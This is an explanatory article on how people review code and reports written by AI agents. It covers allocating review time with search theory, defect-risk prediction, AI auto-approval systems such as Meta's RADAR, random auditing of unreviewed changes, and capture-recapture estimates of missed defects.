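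In the same data, reviewers paid less attention to each file as changes grew. The odds that any given file received a comment fell by 8.7% with each additional file, so ten more files would cut those odds by about 60%. The most important logic in an agent's nine-file change may be in a file whose name starts with W, and the reviewer has no reason to leave that file until last.

When targets are rare, people also answer "negative" more often and miss a larger share of the targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this prevalence effect in work such as identifying blast cells, a rare kind of blood cell. Adding more people may not help, because they all see the same low rate and tend to miss the same cases. This evidence comes from outside code review. If it carries over, better automated checks could make reviewers worse at spotting the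 few defects that remain, because they would rarely see one.

A tool's wrong answer can also mislead an expert who would have done better alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an incorrect AI answer. It also describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. People anchored on the score, and it did not make their decisions more accurate. Neither study involved code, and both concern a single diagnosis or score, which is easier to defer to than a list of review comments.

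The closest evidence from code review is a controlled study of expert developers that Yang and colleagues cite. AI-generated reviews led the developers to focus on different parts of the code and report more minor problems, but they found no more of the severe ones, saved no time and were no more confident in the result. The study is a useful check on the Microsoft survey, where most people felt that AI had made their reviews faster.

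Trust may also build gradually. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers of agents' work approved more and commented less over time. Agarwal and colleagues themselves found that projects came to review more of what agents submit, but both findings could be true if more changes get a review and each review becomes lighter. A reviewer can limit the influence of an AI's comments by reading the request and the riskiest code before reading the comments, though none of these experiments tested that order.

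## Dividing review time within one piece of work

A reviewer who starts with the riskiest code still has to decide when to move on. US Navy researchers faced a similar problem in the Second World War, when they were working out how to search for submarines. They developed optimal search theory, which deals with how to divide a fixed amount of effort among places that differ in how likely they are to contain the target. The theory also applies to review if the places are parts of a change and the aim is to reduce the expected loss from defects.

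### The allocation rule

Let w be the residual risk of a part, measured as the chance of a remaining defect multiplied by its cost. A 20% chance of a defect that would take 40 hours of staff time to put right gives w = 8 hours. After t minutes of reading, the risk that remains is

- w · exp(−t/τ)

where τ (tau) measures how slowly the reader finds defects. If τ is 15, then 15 minutes of reading removes 63% of the risk, and another 15 minutes removes 63% of what is left.

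The next minute in a part removes about (w/τ) · exp(−t/τ). If that minute would remove more risk in the fee code than in the waiver form, the reviewer should move a minute from the form to the code. The division is best when no such move helps, so the next minute must be worth the same amount, λ (lambda), in every part that the reviewer reads. Solving for t gives

- t = τ · ln(w / λτ) if w is greater than λτ
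- t = 0 otherwise

where λ takes whatever value makes the times add up to the budget. A part gets no time if even its first minute would remove less than λ.

Liang Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, gives a general version of this rule that requires only that zero effort finds nothing and that each extra minute finds less than the one before. The exponential curve used here is a special case. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered that curve fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks elsewhere.

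Code review may be one of the harder cases. Someone new to the code may need ten minutes to understand it before finding anything, in which case it is better to read fewer parts properly. The rule also assumes that reading one part doesn't help with another, which is false where two parts meet. When checking whether the server and the page agree, the reviewer should treat both as one part. Reading will not reveal some defects, such as the checksum that Copilot invented. Those should be left to an automated check and not counted towards w.

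### An hour for four parts

Suppose the library's late-fee change also adds a reminder email, and the reviewer has an hour. The table gives risks in hours of later work and uses τ = 15 throughout.

| Part | Risk | Even reading | Risk left | Best division | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee sent from server to page | 8 | 15 min | 2.94 | 30.4 min | 1.05 |
| Fee rule | 4 | 15 min | 1.47 | 20.0 min | 1.05 |
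| Waiver form | 2 | 15 min | 0.74 | 9.6 min | 1.05 |
| Reminder email | 1 | 15 min | 0.37 | 0 min | 1.00 |
| Total (before rounding) | 15 | 60 min | 5.52 | 60 min | 4.16 |

The best division leaves about a quarter less risk than reading all the parts evenly. It brings three of the parts down to the same level, 1.05 hours. The reminder email starts just below that level, so it would get time only if the reviewer had more than about 62 minutes.

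Having less review time makes the division more uneven. Reducing the risk at the seam between server and page from 8 to 4, the fee rule's starting risk, takes 10.4 minutes. A reviewer with only ten minutes should therefore spend all of them on the seam.

By the same figures, one more minute of reading after the first hour would still save about four minutes of later work. If a minute of reading is worth as much as a minute of later work, the reviewer should continue until the total reaches almost two and a half hours. Any time beyond 62 minutes should be split evenly among the four parts, as *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) proves for searches with an exponential curve.

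Parts usually differ in length, and a longer part has a larger τ. Suppose a long file has a risk of 6 hours and a τ of 30 minutes, while a short one has a risk of 2 hours and a τ of 4 minutes. The first minute saves 0.2 hours in the long file and 0.5 hours in the short one, so the reviewer should start with the short one even though it contains less risk.

### When the estimates are wrong

The reviewer may have misjudged the risks. For example, the page may already display the fee correctly, but the reminder email will go to every member, including those who owe nothing. If the true risks are 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the division that seemed best leaves about 10.8 hours. Dividing the reading time evenly still leaves 5.52 hours, because it doesn't depend on the estimates.

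Hong proves that a search plan that is optimal according to the searcher's beliefs can have a lower true chance of success than another plan at every moment. The chance of success approaches 100% as the search gets longer, whatever the searcher believes, but reviewers rarely have time for a search that long.

A complete reversal is an extreme error, but if its probability is more than about one in five, spreading review time evenly is better on average than the division in the table. A less drastic precaution is to give every part a minimum amount of time and divide the rest by the rule.

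| Minimum per part | Risk left if the estimates are right | Risk left if the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16 | 10.77 |
| 5 minutes | 4.25 | 8.83 |
| 10 minutes | 4.52 | 7.09 |
| 15 minutes (even reading) | 5.52 | 5.52 |

A five-minute minimum adds about 0.09 hours of risk if the estimates are right and avoids almost two hours if they are reversed, so it is worth having if the chance of a reversal is above about 4%. A ten-minute minimum is better for a reviewer with little basis for the estimates.

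### How well software predicts where defects are

Research on effort-aware defect prediction indicates how good such estimates can be. According to *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022), Kamei and colleagues were the first to apply this approach to individual changes. They asked what share of defects a reader would find by inspecting only the 20% of lines a model ranked riskiest. They chose 20% because earlier work had found most defects in about a fifth of the code. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) acknowledges that there is "nothing magical" about 20%, but *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) still uses it.

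Reviewers can rank files by the probability that each is defective or by defect density, which accounts for file size. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) considers density-based measures more realistic. The allocation rule supports this, since longer files take more time to read.

The predictions themselves can be weak. *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020) ranked individual lines, and the top 20% contained a median of 26% to 27% of the defective lines. Competing methods found 17% to 22%, and random selection would find about 20%.

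A ranking that is only slightly better than chance is hardly worth following. Suppose one of five equally long parts of a change contains 27% of the risk and the other four share the rest equally. With the same τ as before, dividing an hour of review evenly leaves 44.9% of the risk, and the best division leaves 44.3%.

Specific evidence about the code can guide reviewers better. *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) ranked static analysis warnings, and the top 5% included more than half of those likely to be real bugs. Developers confirmed 27 of the 60 top-ranked warnings submitted to their projects. *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction* (2018) reports that predictions for whole changes disappointed at Google but proved useful at Ubisoft.

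These methods were mostly trained on code that people wrote, so they may work poorly on code written by agents. For a single agent-written change, reviewers will probably learn more by checking whether a test covers the connection between components, or whether the agent opened the file the change depends on, than by counting the bugs that file had last year.

### After a check covers a seam

An automated check can greatly change the estimates. Suppose the reviewer adds an end-to-end test that compares the fee with an expected amount taken from the request, and this cuts the risk at the seam from 8 hours to 2.

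| Part | Risk after the test | Best division before | Best division after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee sent from server to page | 2 | 30.4 min | 15.0 min |
| Fee rule | 4 | 20.0 min | 25.4 min |
| Waiver form | 2 | 9.6 min | 15.0 min |
| Reminder email | 1 | 0 min | 4.6 min |

The new division leaves 2.94 hours of risk, down from the original 4.16. Adding the test but keeping the old division would leave 3.37 hours, so the test accounts for most of the improvement. Moving the reading time saves another 26 minutes of later work without adding review time.

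A reviewer should therefore spend less time on each seam as checks cover more of it. In this example, the seam would get no reading time if the test brought its risk below about half an hour. This applies only to checks that run the real code on both sides of the seam.

### Defects that are hard to correct

The rule assumes that every defect found is removed, but some are much easier to correct than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer by multiplying the chance that it is wrong by its impact and by how directly a reviewer could correct it, then dividing by the cost of review. The paper tested this score on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong.

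When there was time to review a fifth of the answers, ranking by risk alone and ranking by the new score caught almost the same number of wrong answers. But with the new score, about 102 of the wrong answers caught could be corrected using the available evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone. Ranking by the new score left 71.6% of all wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 88.1% for risk alone.

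This improvement came from favoring easy corrections. The new ranking caught nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the 60 "scope distortions", such as a claim that goes further than its evidence. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, the new ranking left more error unreviewed than ranking by risk alone. A program can often compare a number with the table it came from, so a person reviewing a report should probably spend their time mostly on scope.

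Reviewers also gain little from reading something if no finding would change what happens next. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) ranked cases by how much a human reader's input was likely to improve the decision. At every review budget in one setting, this ranking did better than one based on how close the decision was. It had no systematic advantage in another setting, where human input could do little to improve decisions.

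### What guidance does for reviewers

In the Microsoft survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% of developers said they prioritize which parts of a change they pay attention to. This ranked alongside allocating more time among the most helpful ways to manage attention. A quarter of those asked how they use AI for review said it helps them prioritize parts of a change.

The usual alphabetical list of files gives reviewers little help. Rahman and colleagues' study of file order cites an earlier survey of 1,355 developers, in which only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looked in the review comments of 100 popular projects for other orders, including tests first, largest edits first, and files closest to the change's description first.

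*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a guided review of agent-written changes, designed with developers. The reviewer starts with an overview, then moves on to individual files and then to short pieces of code, with risk ratings for each file and line. Of 43 practitioners who watched a demonstration, 63% expected it to reduce their overall effort. The practitioners did not use it to review code, so the study can't show whether it helps people find defects. Heander and colleagues discarded 54 of the 97 survey responses because an AI appeared to have written them.

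*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found in a controlled experiment that comments from an AI reviewer didn't help people find more high-severity defects. The paper suggests using such comments at the end of a manual review, as a complement to it.

Guidance does not necessarily make people miss other problems, though. *First Come First Served* describes an experiment in which seeing a comment about one bug did not lead reviewers to overlook bugs of other types.

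The best evidence for reviewing in a particular order concerns tests. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a controlled experiment in which people who read the tests first found more defects in the tests than those who read them last, and the same proportion of defects in the main code. Yet *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) found that reviewers focused first on the main code 74.33% of the time.

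### A reading order for one change or report

The order below is based on the allocation rule and on the evidence about which defects survive automated checks. None of these studies tested the order itself. Reviewers should decide how long to spend on each step before starting, or the later steps will get only the time left over.

| Step | In a software change | In a report | Signs that the order is wrong |
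|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and omissions | Compare the request with the features and the tests' expected results | Compare the question with the conclusions, and ask what the reader still needs to know | Later steps keep finding missing features or misread requests |
| Unchecked seams | Check units, settings and field meanings that no test crosses | Open the sources and data behind the main conclusions | The step only confirms what a check has already shown |
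| Irreversible or security-relevant parts | Read code that deletes records, moves money, grants access or installs packages | Check advice that someone will act on before anyone can correct it | An error here could cost more than all the others together, so it should come first |
| Core reasoning | Work out one or two cases by hand | Trace the main inference back to the raw data | The task is a bug fix or a calculation, so this should come straight after the request |
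| Random remainder | Read randomly chosen lines that the other steps left out | Check randomly chosen claims | It finds defects as serious as those in the earlier steps |

**Intent and omissions** come first because they are quick to check and a problem there may make the rest of the review unnecessary. A close reading of the code is wasted if the change duplicates other work or the project doesn't want it, as with many of the rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues examined. One developer told Newman and colleagues that knowing an AI had written a whole change raised the question of "if this change is the right change at all".

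Reading the tests' expected results at this point can also show that the AI misread the request. In the library's case, the reviewer can spot the free-days error from one line of the test, before opening the fee code.

**Unchecked seams** come next because a reviewer can often settle each one with a short comparison, such as whether both sides record amounts in cents. They also include the project's unwritten rules, which an agent may never have seen. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 reviewers, 158 explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve. The most common reason was missing project context (40.5%). This step may take only a minute for a bug fix that adds no fields, settings or packages.

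**Irreversible and security-relevant parts** deserve time even when a defect is unlikely, because w includes the harm a defect would do as well as its probability. If the waiver form deletes the original fee, the library can't restore it by withdrawing the change. If the form only marks the fee as waived, a mistake is easy to undo and the form can be reviewed later. A reviewer should skip this step when nothing in the change is irreversible or security-relevant. *Less is More* (2022), which describes an experiment with security checklists, raises the concern that irrelevant items might make a review worse.

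**Core reasoning** often needs the most time in total, but it is slow to check, so the first few minutes spent on it are worth less. In Hong's example, two locations are equally likely, but one takes twice as long to search. The searcher starts with the quick location but, once both searches are under way, spends two thirds of each additional hour on the slow one.

It helps to work out the answer independently before following the agent's argument. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 20.5% of reviewers said they rewrite at least part of the difficult logic to verify an AI-written change, compared with 11.1% for a human-written one. Reviewers should take this step earlier when checking a bug fix, given the wrong diagnoses Cai and colleagues found.

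**The random remainder** tests the reviewer's estimates, because it covers material that seemed safe. It can't certify the rest of the work. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how often a reviewer who checks five random claims in a bad report finds no error and passes it. The paper confirms the figures with collections of claims from fact-checking datasets, assuming that the reviewer judges every checked claim correctly.

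| Claims in the report | False claims | Chance that five checks miss them all | Checks needed for 80% confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 22% | 5 |
| 80 | 2 | 88% | 40 |

The last column assumes that the report had a 50% chance of being free of errors before the review. For the longer report, five clean checks raise that chance only to 53%, so asking the agent for a shorter report may do more good than adding a few random checks.

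An error in the sample is much more informative. If the 80-claim report had two false claims, five checks would find at least one only 12% of the time; if it had 20, they would do so 77% of the time. A reviewer who finds an error should suspect many more, stop relying on the original estimates, and divide the remaining time more evenly.

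## Deciding which changes people read, and auditing the rest

A team with thousands of changes in its queue has to decide which ones people will read. Some teams use a routing rule, which lets software approve certain changes and sends the rest to people. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that its AI reviewer can give one of the approvals a project requires, although the setting is off by default. In November, InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported that PyTorch, an open-source AI library, lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the library's maintainers. That system is an open-source version of RADAR, the Meta system that Adams and colleagues described in May 2026.

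### How RADAR works

RADAR puts each change through several stages, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person.

The review process starts with the source of the change. Fixed scripts make some routine edits, such as updating calls to a function that has moved. These edits need no risk score or AI review because people have already approved the script. AI agents make other changes by following runbooks, which are saved prompts for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. The remaining changes come from people, who may also have used AI.

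RADAR then checks eligibility. A runbook qualifies if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, people rejected or reverted few of them, and there were enough of them to judge. RADAR also limits how many changes each runbook can merge in a day, with a limit of up to 2,000 for those with the best records. A human author needs a suitable role and a team on call to deal with problems.

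Static checks then exclude changes to open-source code, to code covered by financial reporting law, and to files on a blocklist. A model called the Diff Risk Score ranks the remaining changes by how likely they are to cause an incident. The threshold depends on the source.

| Source of the change | Changes that qualify by risk score | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Approved fixed script | All | No |
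| Runbook on the trusted list | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other runbooks and AI bots | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Human author | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

The limit is strictest for people because a person's next change could do anything, while a trusted runbook repeats one narrow task and has a track record. Groups within Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has loosened its limit for bots so much that it effectively relies on the AI review alone.

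The AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each edit into a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, or a risky one, such as a logic error or a security weakness. It approves the change only if it classes every edit as safe and rates its confidence at least 8 out of 10. The model assigns this score itself, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of being right.

Final validation uses deterministic checks, which don't depend on a model's judgment. An approved bot change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can merge immediately and have a colleague review the change afterward. RADAR waives that review if the change passes a stricter test.

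### What it means to flag a tenth of the changes

Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 200 of 100,000 changes will cause an incident. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports about that rate at Meta.

- Of the 10,000 flagged changes, 120 cause an incident, or 1.2%.
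- Of the 90,000 unflagged changes, 80 cause an incident, or 0.089%.

A flagged change is therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But 40% of the changes that cause incidents go unflagged, and 98.8% of flagged changes cause no incident. A flag is a good reason to read a change, but not enough to justify rejecting it. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) similarly concludes that predictions made when a change is submitted are useful for triage but not for deciding acceptance.

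Measured results at Meta were weaker than the illustration. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version of the score on 181,052 changes and 305 severe incidents from 2023. *DRS-OSS* (2025) tested an open-source score on commits that introduced bugs into Apache projects. Most of those bugs were not incidents, so its result isn't directly comparable with Meta's.

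| Score | Changes flagged | Harmful changes caught | Risk of a flagged change relative to an unflagged one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration by Adams and colleagues | 10% | 60% | 13.5 times |
| Abreu and colleagues | 10% | 42.3% | 6.6 times |
| Abreu and colleagues | 50% | 88.5% | 7.7 times |
| *DRS-OSS* | 30% | 86.4% | 14.8 times |

A model trained to judge the risk of a change does much better than a general-purpose model asked to do the same. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 2,980 changes at Amazon Prime Video, 149 of which had caused incidents. The trained model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found about 117 of the 149, but the reported precision implies that the trained model flagged about 127 changes in total and Claude about 740.

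### What RADAR's results show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. Their revert rate was a third of that for other changes, and their incident rate was a fiftieth. Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible if taken literally. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, interprets this as closing changes 3.3 times as fast, or in about 70% less time.

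RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents, so its low incident rate doesn't show that automated review is safer than human review. In the 2023 data from Abreu and colleagues, collected before RADAR existed, the safest half of the changes caused only 11.5% of severe incidents. RADAR's eligibility rules and AI review then remove more of the risky changes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't randomized.

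The rates may also make the result look better than it is, because they are calculated over all changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. People will have reviewed many of those, and any that never merged could not have caused an incident.

More relevant evidence comes from Meta, where experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. But they made this judgment in hindsight, and it doesn't cover smaller defects that someone will have to correct later.

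A fair test would send a random half of the changes that passed every stage to human reviewers as well. Any difference in later reverts or incidents would be due to the human review. If the incident rate is a fiftieth of 0.2%, or 4 in 100,000, the test would need about 590,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, so people would have to read more changes than RADAR has reviewed so far. Reverts are a more practical measure because about 4,700 changes in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 0.5% to 1%.

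Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe an earlier randomized test of review at Meta in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. They took more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5% and gave a random group an extra reviewer and a warning before merging. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. This is encouraging, although the test measured risk scores rather than the number of incidents.

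### Results at other companies

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* comes closest to a fair test of unread changes. Vercel, a web hosting company, had a language model label each change as low or high risk, then let the low-risk ones merge without review. It reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time, so the gap could easily be chance. Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have chosen the ones they were less sure about.

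The workload of Vercel's human reviewers fell from 13 changes a week to about five, and large high-risk changes waited 9.0 hours for a first review instead of 24.7. But the one rollback linked to an incident followed a change that the model had labeled high risk and a person had approved.

Several other companies published results in 2026. *AI is approving our pull requests* (Intercom, 2026) describes the system at Intercom, a customer support software company. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes one at Assembled, which also makes customer support software, and *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes one at the backup company Rewind.

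| Company | Share approved without a person | Not eligible | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 58% | 100 or more files, protected parts of the code | No reverts among 671 unreviewed changes |
| Assembled | 43% | 1,000 or more lines, login, billing | Reverts steady at 0.8% |
| Rewind | About 40% | Login, secrets, encryption | No reverts in two weeks |
| Intercom | 19% | Large changes | Revert rate of 0.53% for AI-written backend code, 5.39% for human-written |

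These are the companies' own accounts, and most cover only weeks or months. During one of Rewind's two weeks, the AI reviewer's verdicts had no effect. Intercom compares revert rates by who wrote the code, not by who reviewed it, and people may have kept the harder changes for themselves. Intercom also notes that people had approved all the product changes that caused its past outages, but this is weak evidence if people approved nearly every change at the time. The results suggest that unread low-risk changes don't quickly cause obvious trouble, but they can't rule out defects that take longer to notice, such as the library's 60-cent overcharge.

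### Auditing what nobody read

Reverts and incidents reveal only defects that someone noticed. To find the others, a team has to read some of the unread changes, and a program should choose them at random. Vercel's engineers voluntarily reviewed 43% of low-risk changes, and people at Rewind agreed with about 99% of the AI approvals they also reviewed. Neither set was a random sample, so neither shows how many defects the unread changes contain.

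Suppose a team merged 10,000 changes without human review last month, then carefully reads 300 of them and finds no defects. If 1% of the changes were defective, the probability that a sample of 300 contained none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore set a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the defect rate, which still allows about 100 defective changes among the 10,000. When a sample of n changes has no defects, this bound is roughly 3/n.

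| Result of reading 300 changes | 95% upper bound | Possible defective changes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No defects | 1.0% | About 100 |
| One defect | 1.6% | About 160 |
| Three defects | 2.6% | About 260 |
| No defects, but the readers would catch only half | 2.0% | About 200 |

Reading 300 changes at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Lowering the bound to ten defective changes would require reading about 2,600 of the 10,000 and finding no defects. Auditing is therefore a practical way to detect a routing rule that has gone badly wrong, but proving that a rule is nearly perfect takes much longer.

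The last row of the table matters because auditors miss defects too. A team can estimate what share they catch by planting known defects in the sample and removing them before anything is used. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer found 11 of 27 defects planted in a medical manuscript. If an auditor caught the same share, a clean sample of 300 would put the upper bound on the defect rate at about 2.4%, not 1%. The AI reviewer found five of six errors in the names of reporting standards but only one of nine style errors, so the planted defects should resemble the ones the team worries about.

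The audit should cover the code as well as the AI reviewer's comments. Rewind's quarterly review includes a sample of its AI reviewer's comments, which can show whether they are getting worse but won't reveal defects the reviewer didn't comment on. Including some changes that people approved also helps, as long as the auditors don't know which ones those are. If these changes have as many defects as the others after adjusting for risk, the team is probably getting little from the time people spend reviewing.

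### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two reviewers who examine the same changes separately can estimate how many defects neither of them found. Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues first applied it to software inspection, treating each inspector's findings as one capture.

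Suppose Ana finds 20 defects, Ben finds 15, and ten are on both lists. Ben found ten of Ana's 20, so his recall seems to be about half. His 15 defects should then be about half of the total, which gives 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. In general,

- estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and m is the number both found. For small counts, Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, is less biased. Here it gives 29.5.

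The method assumes that a defect found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. That fails if some defects are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 20 easy defects, each of which either reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average each reviewer finds 20 defects, about 16 of which the other also finds, so together they find about 24. The formula estimates a total of 25, which suggests that one defect remains, but about 16 do.

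Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, and a large overlap can mean that the reviewers are similar rather than thorough. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that the count always depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. Two AI models are a poor pair because they tend to miss the same bugs. A person and an AI model, or a reader and an end-to-end test, are more likely to miss different ones.

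Other errors push the estimate up. If five of Ben's 15 reports are false alarms, only ten are real, and the estimated total should be 20, not 30. Someone should confirm each finding before counting it. The estimate will also be too high if Ana concentrates on the server and Ben on the page, because they will then have few findings in common.

### How a routing rule goes out of date

A new model can change the mix of defects even if the rule stays the same. A runbook's 60-day record comes from its use with a particular model, so if Meta replaced that model, the record would be weak evidence about the new one. Abreu and colleagues warn that their risk models may get worse over time and need retraining, and Kurup and colleagues have not yet tested whether a model trained on earlier changes works on later ones. A percentile threshold can hide the problem, because a rule that selects the safest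 50% of changes still selects half of them even if all of them have become riskier.

A sign of this decay is that audits find more defects, or new kinds of defect, after a model release. The remedy is to treat a new model as a new rule. Stark (2026) says in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* that Ona, which sells tools for coding agents, treats swapping the AI reviewer's model as a material policy change that needs a senior manager's approval. The same should apply to the model that writes the code. After either change, the team can run the rule in shadow mode for a few weeks, recording what it would have approved while people still read everything. Vercel did this before its launch and set limits in advance, such as stopping if the revert rate tripled.

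People also adapt their work to the rule. Ona and Assembled limit automatic approval to changes of fewer than 1,000 lines, and both report that engineers began writing smaller ones. Meta's risk tool recommends smaller changes to authors whose change scores too high. Small changes are usually easier to review, so much of this shift is welcome. But if the library's agent sent the server code and the page as separate changes, each would look safe, and no reviewer would see the mismatch between cents and dollars.

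A cluster of changes just under the limit suggests harmful splitting, as do several approved changes to one feature within a few days. Scoring and testing related changes together addresses this. Assembled also tracks each engineer's approval rate, partly to check whether anyone is gaming the system.

The size of a change is a weak measure of its risk. In North's example, a 12-line database change that adds an index to a table of 50 million rows can lock the table and take the service down. In the Prime Video study, a model that used only measures of size did much worse than one that used the structure of the code, and removing size from the full model made almost no difference. A size limit still makes sense because a reviewer can only take in so much, which is why Rewind sets its limit at about 10,000 lines.

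Rare, severe failures are the hardest problem because they leave no history to base a rule on. A runbook with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident with each change has a 61% chance of a clean record after 500 changes. Meta's older risk model used past incidents in the same file or folder as a warning, which doesn't help with code that has never failed. A random audit won't help much either, because at 4 incidents per 100,000 changes, a sample of 300 has about a 1% chance of including a change that caused one.

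The available signs are indirect, such as a serious problem that engineers caught only during a staged rollout, or a planted severe defect that the rule approved. The remedy is to route these changes by how much harm they could do, whatever their score. Vercel's model labeled 92% of security changes as high risk. Alone, it would let the other 8% through without human review, but a fixed rule also requires a person to review changes to protected parts of the code. Rewind has similar rules for login, secrets and encryption, and its AI reviewer can't override them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests a second check on routing decisions, which would be most useful for changes just outside the protected areas. For the library, a fixed rule might require a person to read any change that charges members or deletes records, even if it is one line long and similar changes have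 never caused a problem.
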